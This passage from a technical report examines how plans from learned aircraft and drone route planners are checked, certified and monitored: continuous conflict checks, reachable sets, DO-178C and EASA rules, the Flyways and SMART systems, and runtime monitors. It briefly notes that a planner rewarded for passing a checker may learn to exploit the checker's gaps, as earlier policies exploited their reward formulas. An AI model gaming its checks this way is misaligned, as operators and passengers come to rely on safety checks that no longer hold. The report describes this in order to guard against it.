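|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 3.31 miles | 6.25 miles | 8.75 miles |
| 30 s | 4.64 miles | 5.34 miles | 6.88 miles |
| 10 s | 4.96 miles | 5.04 miles | 5.63 miles |
| 1 s | 5.00 miles | 5.00 miles | 5.06 miles |

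Large margins can reject safe plans. A straight leg that passes 5.5 miles from the storm is safe, but if the plan is checked at one-minute points and one of them falls near the leg's closest approach, the leg fails the 6.25-mile test. Checking more frequent points allows a smaller margin but takes more computing time. *FACTO* (2026), a paper on planning for robot arms, describes the same choice between dense checking and conservative bounds.

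A continuous check needs neither. For a straight leg from P to Q and a storm centred at C, the closest place lies a fraction

s = (C − P) · (Q − P) / |Q − P|²

of the way along the leg, with s cut off at 0 and 1. In the worst case above, with the storm at (0, 0), P at (−3.75, 3.31) and Q at (3.75, 3.31), s is 0.5. The closest place is (0, 3.31), and the checker rejects the leg after a single calculation.

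This formula also works for two aircraft, because if each flies straight at constant speed, their relative position moves in a straight line. Sampling is much more dangerous here. Two aircraft flying head-on at 450 knots each close by 15 miles a minute. If positions are sampled once a minute, the aircraft could be 7.5 miles apart at one sample, pass through the same place 30 seconds later, and be 7.5 miles apart again at the next sample. The check would miss the collision.

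The way to check a curved path depends on how the plan describes the curve. Narkawicz and Munoz (2015), in *A Formally Verified Conflict Detection Algorithm for Polynomial Trajectories*, proved that their method finds every conflict and raises no false alarms when both paths are polynomials, which are weighted sums of powers of time. They note that for nonlinear paths in general, an algorithm can have one of these properties but not both. The BYU MAGICC Lab's *4D Flight Path Conflict Detection and Resolution* describes the paths of autonomous aircraft with fifth-order polynomials and checks them using Sturm sequences, which count algebraically how often a polynomial crosses zero in an interval. The method subtracts the square of the minimum allowed distance from the square of the horizontal distance between two aircraft. If the result starts positive and never crosses zero, the aircraft keep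 their horizontal separation throughout.

Elango and colleagues instead add up the violation over time. For the storm, the total would be

y = ∫ max(0, 5 − d(t))² dt

where d(t) is now the distance from the storm at time t. The total is zero only if the aircraft never comes closer than 5 miles. They put this condition into the planner's own calculation, but a checker could compute the same total for a plan from any source, provided that it integrates in small enough steps.

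A mathematical guarantee may also not fully apply to the program that implements it. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), a paper on avoiding hidden moving obstacles, gives guarantees for continuous time, but its software enforces the limits only at sampled times. The paper acknowledges that violations are still possible between those times.

### Tubes and reachable sets

Even a continuous check tests a line that the aircraft will not follow exactly. In hardware tests for *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026), small quadcopters left the straight lines between their waypoints because of tracking errors, uncertain position estimates and outside disturbances. The checker therefore has to bound the aircraft's possible positions.

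Karr and Vivona surrounded the predicted path with a "tube" that allows for errors in altitude, sideways errors, and early or late arrival. For example, an aircraft that should cover 7 miles in its first minute but covers 8 reaches the 7-mile point 7.5 seconds early.

The tube changes shape along the route. Its altitude limits are narrow in level flight. Just before the planned descent, the lower limit drops because the aircraft may start down early, while the upper limit stays close to the path to avoid false alarms about aircraft cruising above. The sideways limits widen in turns.

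Two plans conflict if the aircraft could lose separation while staying inside the tubes around their predicted paths, even if the paths themselves are far enough apart. Wider tubes miss fewer conflicts but cause more false alarms, and Karr and Vivona judged that a missed alert would probably be much worse than a false one. Their method misses no conflict as long as both aircraft stay in their tubes, but it does not account for a pilot who decides to depart from the plan.

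The check must combine the tube, which allows for drift, with the sampling margin, which allows for the gaps between points. If the aircraft may drift 1 mile sideways, its planned path must stay at least 6 miles from the storm's centre instead of 5. With straight legs and one-minute points, every point must then be at least √(6² + 3.75²) = 7.1 miles from the centre, where 3.75 miles is half the distance between points.

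Similarly, under the European Commission's U-space regulation, each drone flight authorisation comes with deviation thresholds, and the operator must keep the drone within them.

A tube's width can come from past prediction errors. A reachable set comes from a model of the aircraft. The calculation starts with the set X₀ of all the positions and speeds the aircraft might have at the beginning. At each step it applies the equations of motion f to every state in the set, with every disturbance w that the designers allow, such as gusts up to a stated strength:

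X_{k+1} = { f(x, u(x), w) : x in X_k, w in W }

Here u(x) is the autopilot's command in state x, and W is the set of allowed disturbances. The plan passes if every set X_k lies entirely inside permitted space and the last one lies inside the arrival area.

Computers usually can't calculate these sets exactly, so they calculate larger ones that are certain to contain them. If the larger set avoids the storm, so does the aircraft, as long as the model and the assumed limits on disturbances are right. A plan fails the check if the larger set touches the storm, although the aircraft might never have come near it.

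### Reachable sets as penalties

Some researchers prefer to build the safety check into the planner. Taye, Valenti and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Scalable Real-Time Trajectory Planning Framework for Urban Air Mobility*, call the usual approach "design-then-verify" and argue that it wastes computation and often fails to provide the necessary guarantees. In their system for air taxis, each aircraft estimates its neighbours' reachable sets by simulating random manoeuvres, then chooses its own next action. An aircraft gains points for approaching its destination and loses them for entering a neighbour's reachable set. The system calculates the value of each action with a formula instead of a trained network, but it weighs progress against safety much as learned planners do through their rewards.

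Taye and colleagues tested it in a simulation where every aircraft had to cross the centre of an area 15 km in radius, with 25 runs for each number of aircraft. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two aircraft came within 152 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically of each other. The table shows the average number of near mid-air collisions per run.

| Aircraft | Penalties only | With action shielding | With reward shaping |
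|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 9.96 | 2.61 | 1.48 |

Action shielding removes any action that would take the aircraft into another aircraft's reachable set. If no actions remain, the aircraft uses steep manoeuvres, with bank and climb or descent angles of 30 to 70 degrees. Reward shaping adds reward for moves to states with a higher value.

Taye and colleagues attribute the near collisions to turning a hard limit into a penalty. They also offer a proof that an aircraft can always choose a safe action, but the proof assumes that one exists, and in crowded airspace there may be none. The simulation had no wind, all the aircraft were identical, and each received the exact positions of the others. A checker on the ground doesn't face the problem that leads to the steep manoeuvres, because it can reject a plan while the aircraft waits.

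### Certifying plans from generative models

Nath and colleagues kept the check separate from the planner. They worked with generative models, which learn to produce varied plans by imitating examples. Their method does not depend on how the planner works, so in principle it could also certify plans from reinforcement learning.

The large planner proposes a plan, which stays fixed while a much smaller network, the tracking controller, steers the vehicle along it. At each step, the controller receives the differences between the vehicle's current state and the next few points of the plan, and outputs control commands. For a drone with a known model of its motion, this network had two layers of eight neurons, small enough for the verification tools to handle. These tools calculate reachable sets, which cover every state the drone could reach under this controller from any starting state inside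 a small box, with any disturbance up to a stated size.

The main comparison used a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, in a 5-by-5-metre space with a round obstacle. Each flight lasted five seconds, divided into 100 equal steps. Of 126 plans from a diffusion model, which builds a plan by gradually removing random noise, 78.5% were safe when the drone flew them without corrections. With the tracking controller but no certification, 94.4% were safe. For 108 plans from a related kind of model, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5%. The controller also followed plans from a vision-language model, which draws waypoints from an image and a text instruction, on a simulated wheeled robot. Only 16% of those 50 trials were safe.

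With certification, the figure was 100% in all three cases, for every start in the box. The program achieves this by repeatedly drawing plans from the model and storing only those whose reachable sets touch no obstacle. The planner still proposes unsafe plans as often as before. In use, the vehicle flies the stored plan closest to the one the planner proposes.

The separate check did better than a learned safety filter that overrides dangerous commands. In 1,000 runs with a simulated wheeled robot, the filter kept only 46.4% safe. Nath and colleagues attribute this to the usual training method, which enforces the safety conditions only at sampled states.

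Their own certificate also has a small sampling gap, because it covers the 100 instants of the flight but not the time between them. A drone that crosses the 5-metre space in five seconds moves about 5 cm between instants, so a margin of about 2.5 cm would close the gap.

The computing time is a bigger limitation. On a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, calculating the sets for a five-second flight took about two minutes for the two-dimensional drone and 36 minutes for a three-dimensional one. An operator might accept that wait before take-off, but the drone couldn't wait that long in the air. Once the two-dimensional drone's sets had been calculated, testing them against a new arrangement of obstacles took 0.12 seconds, so an operator could do the slow part in advance. A plan for an airliner would need a coarser model with longer steps, which the study did not test.

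### Training a planner to be easier to check

A planner whose behaviour is more predictable would also waste fewer proposals. Davies and Sagoo (2025), in *Towards Verification of Learning-Based UAS Trajectory Generation in Uncertain Environments*, propose training drone planners on simple situations first, then gradually adding complexity and uncertainty. They argue that this shows developers more clearly how the policy behaves under different conditions, which makes it easier to verify. They also argue that learned systems need new standards, because formal verification standards for drones and AI are lacking.

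In practice, staged training would help by raising the pass rate and showing developers the level of difficulty at which it starts to fall. Developers could then use that level to set the operational design domain, the declared range of conditions in which operators may use the planner. Staged training does not reduce the amount of checking, because each plan still has to pass every test.

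## Why are learned planners first used for plans that are checked before execution?

A dispatcher can wait several minutes for a plan to pass the tests described above, but a crew flying towards a storm may not have that long. The case for using learned planners first on plans that are checked before execution rests partly on this difference. It also assumes that rejecting a plan before departure has only minor consequences, that the people who already approve flights will still approve these ones, and that an operator can trust the checker without trusting the policy.

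Revising a route in flight leaves no spare time, and rejecting a plan has greater consequences than it does before takeoff. On an aircraft with no crew, the new route may also go without human approval. An operator can still rely on a checker, but it must meet a deadline and work with less reliable data.

### Flyways and SMART

Airlines and the FAA already use planning software this way. Two of the systems come from Air Space Intelligence. One is Flyways AI, which Alaska Airlines adopted in 2021. It uses traffic, wind and weather data to suggest routes, which dispatchers can accept or reject. In WLRN's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, Captain Bret Peyton, who runs Alaska's network operations control, said that Flyways does not decide the route or the waypoints. It also did not replace the airline's flight-planning software. A dispatcher who accepts a suggestion sends it to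 the FAA through the usual system, so it needs the same approvals as any other route.

Alaska first tried Flyways for six months in 2020. Popular Science reported in 2021 that the software had found a better route 64% of the time, and that dispatchers had used its route about 30% of the time. Dispatchers accepted nearly half of the suggestions if the 30% refers to all flights, and fewer than a third if it refers only to the suggestions, so they turned down more than half either way. Delta and United also use Flyways. Alaska now credits it with saving roughly a million gallons of fuel a year, but that total does not show how often dispatchers accept its routes today.

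The FAA's SMART system (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) uses about 200 streams of data, including weather, airline schedules and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend routes and departure times. According to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), a team near Washington analyses the data and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to air traffic controllers for consideration. Davis reported in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that specialists review every recommendation and local facilities can reject it. The FAA describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside its existing systems, according to Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*.

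Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, told NPR that the software is for traffic managers, who oversee the airspace as a whole, while controllers remain in charge of keeping aircraft apart. "The machine never makes a decision," he said (KUNR, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, 2026). SMART began operating around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026 and reached all 22 of the FAA's en route centres on 10 November.

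Davis describes SMART as predictive AI and machine learning, not generative AI. Nothing in these accounts indicates that SMART or Flyways uses reinforcement learning. The two systems are evidence of how people handle routes that a program suggests, but not of how well a learned policy plans.

### Time to check, and the cost of a rejection

Alaska operates about 1,500 flights a day. If planning and checking took ten minutes of computing per flight, the airline would need 250 hours of computing a day, which 11 computers could supply if the work arrived evenly. Delay to each flight matters more than total computing time. Alaska reported in 2021 that Flyways routes were 5.3 minutes faster on average, so a check that held the aircraft at the gate for six minutes would cancel that gain. The check therefore has to run while the dispatcher is still preparing the flight, and again if a new forecast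 arrives before departure.

Drone operators may have less time to check a plan, because an order can arrive minutes before take-off. A delivery company that flies the same few routes every day could still use slow checks, such as Nath and colleagues' reachable sets, by doing most of the calculation in advance.

When a dispatcher rejects a route, the flight loses only what the route would have saved. The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights during its first test in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and 80 gallons of fuel (about 240 kg) per flight. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. These figures cover only recommendations that people accepted, so the rejected ones might have saved less.

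A rejected plan can have far worse consequences in the air. In the fuel example above, the flight to Chicago had 4,550 kg on board and needed 4,500 kg. Suppose its planner fails to produce an acceptable new route and the crew circles while the planner runs again. At 2,400 kg an hour, ten minutes of circling burns 400 kg. The spare 50 kg lasts 75 seconds, after which the crew is using fuel meant for reaching the alternate airport or for the 45-minute reserve.

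Even on the ground, rejecting a plan does little harm only if the dispatcher has another one to use. Alaska kept its old planning software, and the airline's Pasha Saleh compared replacing it to open-heart surgery. If an airline stopped using its conventional planner, each rejection would mean a late or cancelled flight.

### What the existing approvals can catch

When a dispatcher files a route, it needs the same release and clearance whatever program proposed it, so an airline can use a learned planner without waiting for regulators to approve the policy itself.

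However, the captain, the dispatcher and the controller each look for particular problems. A controller keeps the flight clear of other traffic but does not recalculate its fuel, and a captain cannot work out the wind at every waypoint by hand shortly before departure. Reviewers also know the usual mistakes of colleagues and conventional software, but a policy can make unfamiliar ones, such as the oddly shaped detours that Alvarez and colleagues noticed. Finding a policy's errors therefore depends heavily on the plan checker.

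On an airliner, most of the approvals still apply after take-off, but the captain and the controller have less time to consider a new route. When a drone changes its own route, an automatic check may be the only one left.

### Trusting the checker

A plan checker is easier to test than a policy because engineers know what each part of it should do. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why the usual methods fail for neural networks. Engineers normally trace each requirement to lines of code and test the software until they have exercised all of it, but they can't trace a network's parameters to a requirement. And because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, one test case can give 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

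A checker consists largely of rules such as the turn-radius formula and the fuel sum. Engineers can write a requirement for each rule and test it in the ordinary way.

But the checker makes the quality of the planner irrelevant to safety only if it never passes an unsafe plan. Suppose that a fraction u of the planner's proposals is unsafe, and that the checker wrongly passes a fraction m of the unsafe ones and passes all the safe ones. The share of unsafe plans among those that pass is then

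(u × m) / (u × m + 1 − u)

If a hypothetical checker misses 1% of unsafe plans and 5% of proposals are unsafe, about 1 in 1,900 of the plans that pass is unsafe. If an airline using it then starts flying in a region unlike the planner's training data, and half of the proposals become unsafe, the share rises to about 1 in 100, even though the checker has not changed.

The operator can anticipate this because the checker's rejection rate rises from about 5% to about 50%. The operator should therefore record this rate and stop using the planner when it jumps.

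Developers can also weaken a checker by using it in training. If a policy earns points whenever the checker passes its plan, it may learn to exploit whatever the checker omits, as the policies described earlier exploited gaps in their reward formulas. Developers can reduce this risk by training with a different set of tests and keeping the final checker out of training.

In flight, the same checker would have to finish before the aircraft reached the hazard, perhaps on a small on-board computer. Engineers might then have to simplify the tests, which could raise m when nobody has time to check the plan again.

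### When does a tool need qualification?

The standards for software installed in aircraft already include rules about when people may use a program's output without having approved the program. Under the main standard, DO-178C, a tool must be qualified if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualification means producing formal evidence that the tool does its job. A companion document, DO-330, sets out the evidence required.

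In *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013), the software consultant Frédéric Pothon explains how a tool's qualification requirements depend on the effect of its errors. A program that generates flight software must meet the strictest requirements because it could put an error into the aircraft. A program that checks whether code follows a coding standard has the lightest requirements because it can only miss an error that someone else made.

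A checking program must meet stricter requirements if developers use its result to justify skipping another verification step and the software they are checking is at one of the two most critical levels. The checking program's developers must then describe everything it does and verify that it works as described. DO-178C relies on several layers of verification because one may catch what another misses, and skipping a step removes a layer.

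The same reasoning applies to a plan checker. It adds a layer of review if dispatchers still review every plan as carefully as before. If the airline shortens their review because the checker has passed the plan, the checker replaces part of that review and needs stronger evidence.

This is an analogy, because DO-178C's tool criteria cover tools for building airborne software and do not apply to dispatch, where a planner produces a route for one flight. Other fields can adopt DO-330, but Pothon explains that a field's own standard must first invoke it, then define when tools need qualification and how strict that qualification should be.

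A planner installed in an aircraft is part of the airborne software rather than a tool in this sense. Its developers have to show that it meets the standards for airborne software, at a level that depends on what could happen if it failed. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that European regulators do not lower that level just because the learned component is one part of a larger system. Moving the planner from the dispatch desk to the aircraft therefore changes the rules that apply as well as the time available.

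In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation regulators in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) argued that the amount of evidence needed for an AI tool should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the tool. A tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". Where nobody verifies the outputs in this way and safety depends on them, EASA wants the tool qualified, with stricter qualification for greater risks.

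This comes closer to route planning because it concerns tools used by "approved organisations", which could include airlines. But EASA presented the paper as a non-binding contribution to international discussion. It left each field to decide which tools need qualification and did not explain how that would work for dispatch. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI-based tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027, alongside its general rules for AI.

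If regulators did apply the principle to trajectory plans, full verification would mean testing everything that could make a plan unsafe, including terrain, fuel, weather and closed airspace. Independent verification would mean that the checker could not use the planner's weather file or training simulator. A dispatcher looking over the route on a screen would not meet either condition.

Under this principle, the checker would also need qualification instead of the planner if the airline relies on the checker's result and nobody verifies it. The airline would still benefit, because engineers know how to qualify conventional software, and the airline could replace or retrain its planner without repeating that qualification.

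### Where the rules for reinforcement learning stand

Regulators and standards bodies began with supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with the right answers. This makes the model's errors easy to define. The FAA, for example, wants applicants to measure precision, which is how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data. A reinforcement-learning planner learns from scores and has no list of expected routes, so its developers need another way to show that its behaviour is correct.

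In late 2026, the main documents stood as follows.

| Document | Coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, for AI that assists people or works with them | Published November 2025; in September 2026 EASA had yet to respond to comments |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Draft guidance, published June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
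| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Supervised learning only, for functions below the two most critical levels | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |
| Reinforcement-learning gap analysis for ED-324/ARP6983 | What the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning | Draft, with a target date of 30 June 2027 |
| FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance | General principles, starting with models that do not learn in service | Published 2024; the FAA settles the details case by case |

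EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the EU's AI Act and expects it to maintain the present level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the agency would extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, had not yet appeared.

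The Concept Paper is guidance and not a regulation. When EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, it said that the new material could open the way to operations in which the person responsible is remote or absent. The paper uses a scale that runs from Level 0 to Level 3:

- At Level 0, AI gathers or analyses information without any link to a decision.
- At Level 1, it helps people gather information or decide.
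- At Level 2, it can take decisions or actions automatically while people oversee it.
- At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention.

A planner that suggests routes to a dispatcher fits Level 1. One that changes an airliner's route while the crew supervises would fit Level 2, and a drone that replans without supervision would fit Level 3. NPA 2025-07 covers systems only up to Level 2, so the drone falls outside it because of both its level and its training method.

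SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, are developing the industry standard together. In their August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), they expected to publish it in June 2026 and to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the first issue as a draft. According to the slides, the first issue covers only models that do not adapt in service, and it cannot be used for any function whose failure would be more serious than "major", the third most severe class in aviation. A planner that could steer an aircraft into terrain with nothing to stop it would be well beyond that limit.

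The FAA has moved case by case. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and starts with learned AI. A frozen policy counts as learned AI. The roadmap also favours starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects, and gaining experience in lower-risk settings such as drones and cargo flights.

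One approved method already covers part of a trajectory plan. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose it as a trial because the pilot always makes the decision, which put the network at Level D, the lowest level with assurance requirements. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain and its training data, and the two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

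The Collins network advises crews in flight, so the FAA has not limited learned components to plans made before departure. The FAA began with a function whose failure has minor effects and whose output a pilot can ignore. Checking a plan before departure is one way to meet those conditions, and advising a pilot who has time to consider the advice is another.

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024), from Delft University of Technology, proposes certification requirements specifically for reinforcement learning. It sorts applications into four levels by how critical and how autonomous they are, from D for minor consequences to A for catastrophic ones. It rates path planning as highly safety-critical even when it only supports a human decision.

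At Level D, the applicant declares that the training environment fairly represents real operations. At Level A, the applicant must train the policy in real but safe operations or in a highly realistic simulator, and cover every possible range of uncertainty. The applicant must also have safeguards that recognise undesirable actions, and must say what will happen when they detect one.

Two of the proposals for Levels A and B would be hard for a neural-network planner to meet. One limits the planner's use to combinations of states and actions already tested in development. A planner that takes the exact wind and temperature at each waypoint as input almost never encounters the same state twice, so the rule could only work if it applied to ranges of values. The other requires new certification after retraining, even if the only purpose is to update the model for a new engine. An operator that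 relies on a qualified checker instead could retrain the planner without changing the checker, as long as the rejection rate did not rise.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a circular problem in which researchers cannot fully measure how a simulator differs from real operations until they deploy a policy, but lack a legal framework for deploying one. Researchers can avoid this problem by having plans checked before flight, because the policy then receives real weather and schedules while the checker and the usual approvals protect the flight. Operators can also learn from shadow operations, in which the planner runs alongside normal work and nobody flies its plans.

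Other researchers are working on how to structure the safety argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for machine learning to reinforcement learning. Its worked example, a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without a collision, is far simpler than a flight through weather and traffic. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

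### Reviewers who stop looking

Checking plans before flight protects passengers less than it seems to if reviewers approve them out of habit. Peyton said that Alaska's dispatchers were sceptical of Flyways at first, but that this changed fairly quickly once they saw its results. Good results are a sound reason to use a tool, but they also give reviewers less reason to look closely, so reviewers may miss the rare bad plan.

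EASA warned the Asia-Pacific regulators that operators may trust AI too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that the regulators ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

Adding more reviewers may not help much if each assumes that another has already checked the plan. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialist catches 90% of flawed routes and a controller, checking independently, catches 90% of the rest. Together they miss 1% of flawed routes. If the controller instead relies on the specialist's check, they miss 10%. SMART's recommendations pass through several offices before reaching a controller, so its safety depends partly on whether each office actually checks them.

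Training affects this too. On 13 October 2026, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. In their letter, quoted by ABC News, they wrote that front-line staff had "little to no input" into its development and had received limited training. Transportation officials say they trained employees and tested the system in phases before expanding it. Ryan (2026) noted in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the expansion went ahead despite concerns in Congress about testing and oversight.

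In the 2021 figures from Alaska, dispatchers turned down most of the suggestions in the trial, which suggests that reviewers don't always approve plans without scrutiny. But these dispatchers were new to the tool, and habits may have changed since. An airline could test its own reviewers by occasionally inserting flawed plans before departure, with a safeguard to stop anyone flying them, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

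Giving people and software different work is a better protection. A program can compare hundreds of points with a terrain map without getting tired, and Pothon notes that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools partly for this reason. The dispatcher can then concentrate on what the program does not take into account, such as a warning from another crew or a forecast that looks wrong. In flight, a crew busy with a storm may accept a new route because it has no time to examine it, so an extra signature adds little safety.

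### The price of caution in an emergency

Keeping learned planners on the ground also has drawbacks. A crew with a critically ill passenger could benefit from getting a good diversion route within seconds, and nobody may have prepared for that emergency. In Alvarez and colleagues' simulations of air taxis, the better policy brought 19 more aircraft in every 100 to a landing site than the rule-based planner did. If real flights gave the same results, banning the policy in the air would mean losing that advantage.

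Those results come only from simulation, and a policy that does well on average may fail in the rare conditions that cause real emergencies. Operators can also get part of the benefit without letting a policy replan in the air, by storing checked diversions from many points along the route before departure. In an emergency, an airline crew could turn onto a stored diversion immediately.

Stored diversions do not cover every combination of failures, and an air taxi with no pilot has nobody to choose between them. In-flight revision is therefore easiest to justify when the alternative is already dangerous. A policy with a 5% chance of failing would be unacceptable for a routine change of route, but it may be the best choice for an aircraft that is running out of power and cannot reach any stored diversion. An operator using a policy this way would need monitors that reliably recognise such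 emergencies, so that the aircraft did not hand control of its route to the policy on an ordinary flight.

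## What must monitors watch once a route can be revised in flight?

A plan that passed every check at the gate can become unsafe on the way, because the checker relied on forecasts and on an aircraft in normal condition. Forecast errors grow with time. If a storm's speed is uncertain by Δv, then after a time t its position is uncertain by

Δx = Δv × t

If the storm's forecast motion is uncertain by 10 knots, its position could be off by 5 nautical miles after 30 minutes and 20 after two hours. Suppose the route to Chicago passes 12 miles from the storm's forecast centre and the limit is 5 miles. The error could use up the spare 7 miles in 42 minutes. After that, the storm could be closer than the limit, and the operator needs a newer weather report to know whether the plan is still safe.

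Ice and damage change what the aircraft can do. The flight in the earlier example had 50 kg of spare fuel. If ice adds enough drag to raise fuel consumption 5% above 2,400 kg an hour, the flight burns an extra 2 kg a minute and uses up the spare fuel in 25 minutes. If damage limits the bank angle to 15 degrees, the turn radius at 450 knots grows from 5.1 miles to 11. On a 90-degree corner the aircraft then passes 4.6 miles inside the waypoint instead of 2.1, perhaps through airspace that the original path avoided.

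An operator can calculate when the forecast error will use up a margin, and give the plan an expiry time. An aircraft that revises its route also needs monitors, because nobody can predict when it will encounter ice, a closed runway or a new instruction from a controller.

### Five monitors around the planner

The usual monitoring arrangement appears in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the international standards body ASTM wrote with drones in mind. An input manager checks incoming data, and a safety monitor tests the behaviour of an unproven component or of the whole aircraft. When a test fails, a switch replaces the component's output with that of a recovery function. Here the unproven component is the learned planner, and the recovery function follows the committed plan or flies a backup manoeuvre.

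F3269 leaves designers to decide what to test. For a learned planner that revises routes, the tests should cover at least the following.

| Monitor | Input | Test | Response to a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft state | Position, altitude, speed, bank angle and fuel | Is the aircraft within its limits, and does it respond normally to commands? | Fly the backup manoeuvre |
| Remaining plan | The committed plan, present fuel, latest weather, airspace and traffic | Would the rest of the plan still pass the plan checker? | Request a new plan, and follow the committed plan only while it is safe |
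| Planner inputs | The numbers that the policy is about to receive | Do they lie within the operational design domain? | Ignore the planner's proposals and keep the committed plan |
| Sensor and data health | Readings, their times, and a second source for each | Are the data recent, plausible and in agreement? | Discard the faulty source, widen the margins or restrict the planner |
| Clearance | The latest clearance, and the route and altitude of the plan | Do they agree? | Stay on the cleared route and ask for an amended clearance |

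The aircraft-state monitor can detect the effects of ice or damage before anyone has found the cause. In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues suggest testing whether the altimeter shows a climb within a second of a climb command, and whether the aircraft has strayed more than 10 metres from its path in the last 30 seconds. Those limits would suit a small drone, and an airliner needs looser ones, but a slow response to commands is a useful warning on any aircraft.

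The monitor for the remaining plan repeats only the checks whose data have changed. Fuel, weather and airspace closures can change during a flight, so those checks may need repeating, while terrain checks do not. The monitor should also test whether the aircraft would still have emergency options within reach. In an example from Schirmer and colleagues, a drone must always be able to reach at least two emergency options at its present battery consumption. A plan can satisfy every limit along its path and still fail this test, for instance by crossing a wide lake on a low battery.

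The operational design domain for the planner's inputs has to reflect the training data. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann studied a neural network that uses camera images to keep a drone on the centre line of a runway. Its developers had trained it only on images taken at 9 a.m. In simulation it worked well around noon, but after 2 p.m. the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway and the system effectively stopped working. The monitor therefore permits its use only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m.

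A route planner's domain would consist of ranges for wind, temperature, trip length and so on. The monitor has to check these variables together, because a strong wind and a short trip might each be common in training but never occur together. He and Schumann describe safe regions as shapes in several variables at once, such as ellipses. The planner can still produce an unsafe route from an input inside the domain, so every proposal goes to the plan checker. When an input falls outside the domain, the aircraft can normally stay on its present route, because the unfamiliar input does not make that route unsafe.

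The data-health monitor compares sources that are unlikely to fail together. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of ADS-B, the signal in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. ADS-B is precise, but an attacker can fake it. A standard from RTCA, a US aviation standards body, therefore requires a drone's collision-avoidance system to confirm each aircraft's position every 10 seconds by interrogating that aircraft directly. The ADS-B and interrogation measurements must be no more than 250 milliseconds apart and agree to within 0.25 nautical miles in range and 200 feet in altitude.

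The range threshold comes from six errors, including the position errors of both aircraft and the delay in each signal. Independent errors rarely all reach their worst values at once, so the standard combines them as

√(185² + 185² + 69² + 77² + 185² + 145²) = 367 metres

or about 0.2 nautical miles, and the threshold sits slightly above that.

If a position fails this test, Torens and colleagues propose limiting the system to outputs that the remaining data support, such as vertical manoeuvres only or lower levels of alert, rather than shutting it down. A learned planner could have similar restrictions. For example, if its weather report is old, it might propose only routes far from any storm.

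The clearance monitor is the hardest to automate, because it needs an up-to-date digital copy of the clearance, and controllers give many instructions by voice. If the crew enters the wrong altitude, the planner and the monitor may both use it. None of the examples from Schirmer and colleagues tests a plan against a clearance, and the closest only test whether the aircraft carries out a command. The monitor also needs exceptions for emergencies and TCAS advisories, or it would flag a pilot who has good reason to depart from the clearance. A drone in U-space has no controller's clearance, but the monitor can check its plan against its flight authorisation and deviation thresholds instead.

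Monitors can also disagree. One may trigger a left turn to avoid a storm while another triggers a command to hold the cleared heading. ASTM requires an arbitrator to settle such conflicts so that the switch receives exactly one instruction at a time. On an airliner, the captain can use emergency authority, but the designers of a drone without a pilot must set the order of priority beforehand, even for combinations of failures they consider unlikely.

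### Testing the present, the forecast or the rate of change

Engineers write a limit as

h(x) ≥ 0

where x is the state of the aircraft and its surroundings, and h is the margin. For the storm, h is the distance from the centre minus 5 miles. For fuel, it is the fuel on board minus the fuel required.

A simple monitor tests whether h is at least zero now. This is often too late. Suppose an aircraft flies straight at the storm at 450 knots and the alarm sounds 5 miles from the centre. Even if the aircraft banks to 30 degrees at once, its turn radius is 5.1 miles, and it passes

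√(5² + 5.1²) − 5.1 = 2.0 miles

from the centre, 3 miles inside the limit. To stay outside, it must begin the turn at a distance D for which

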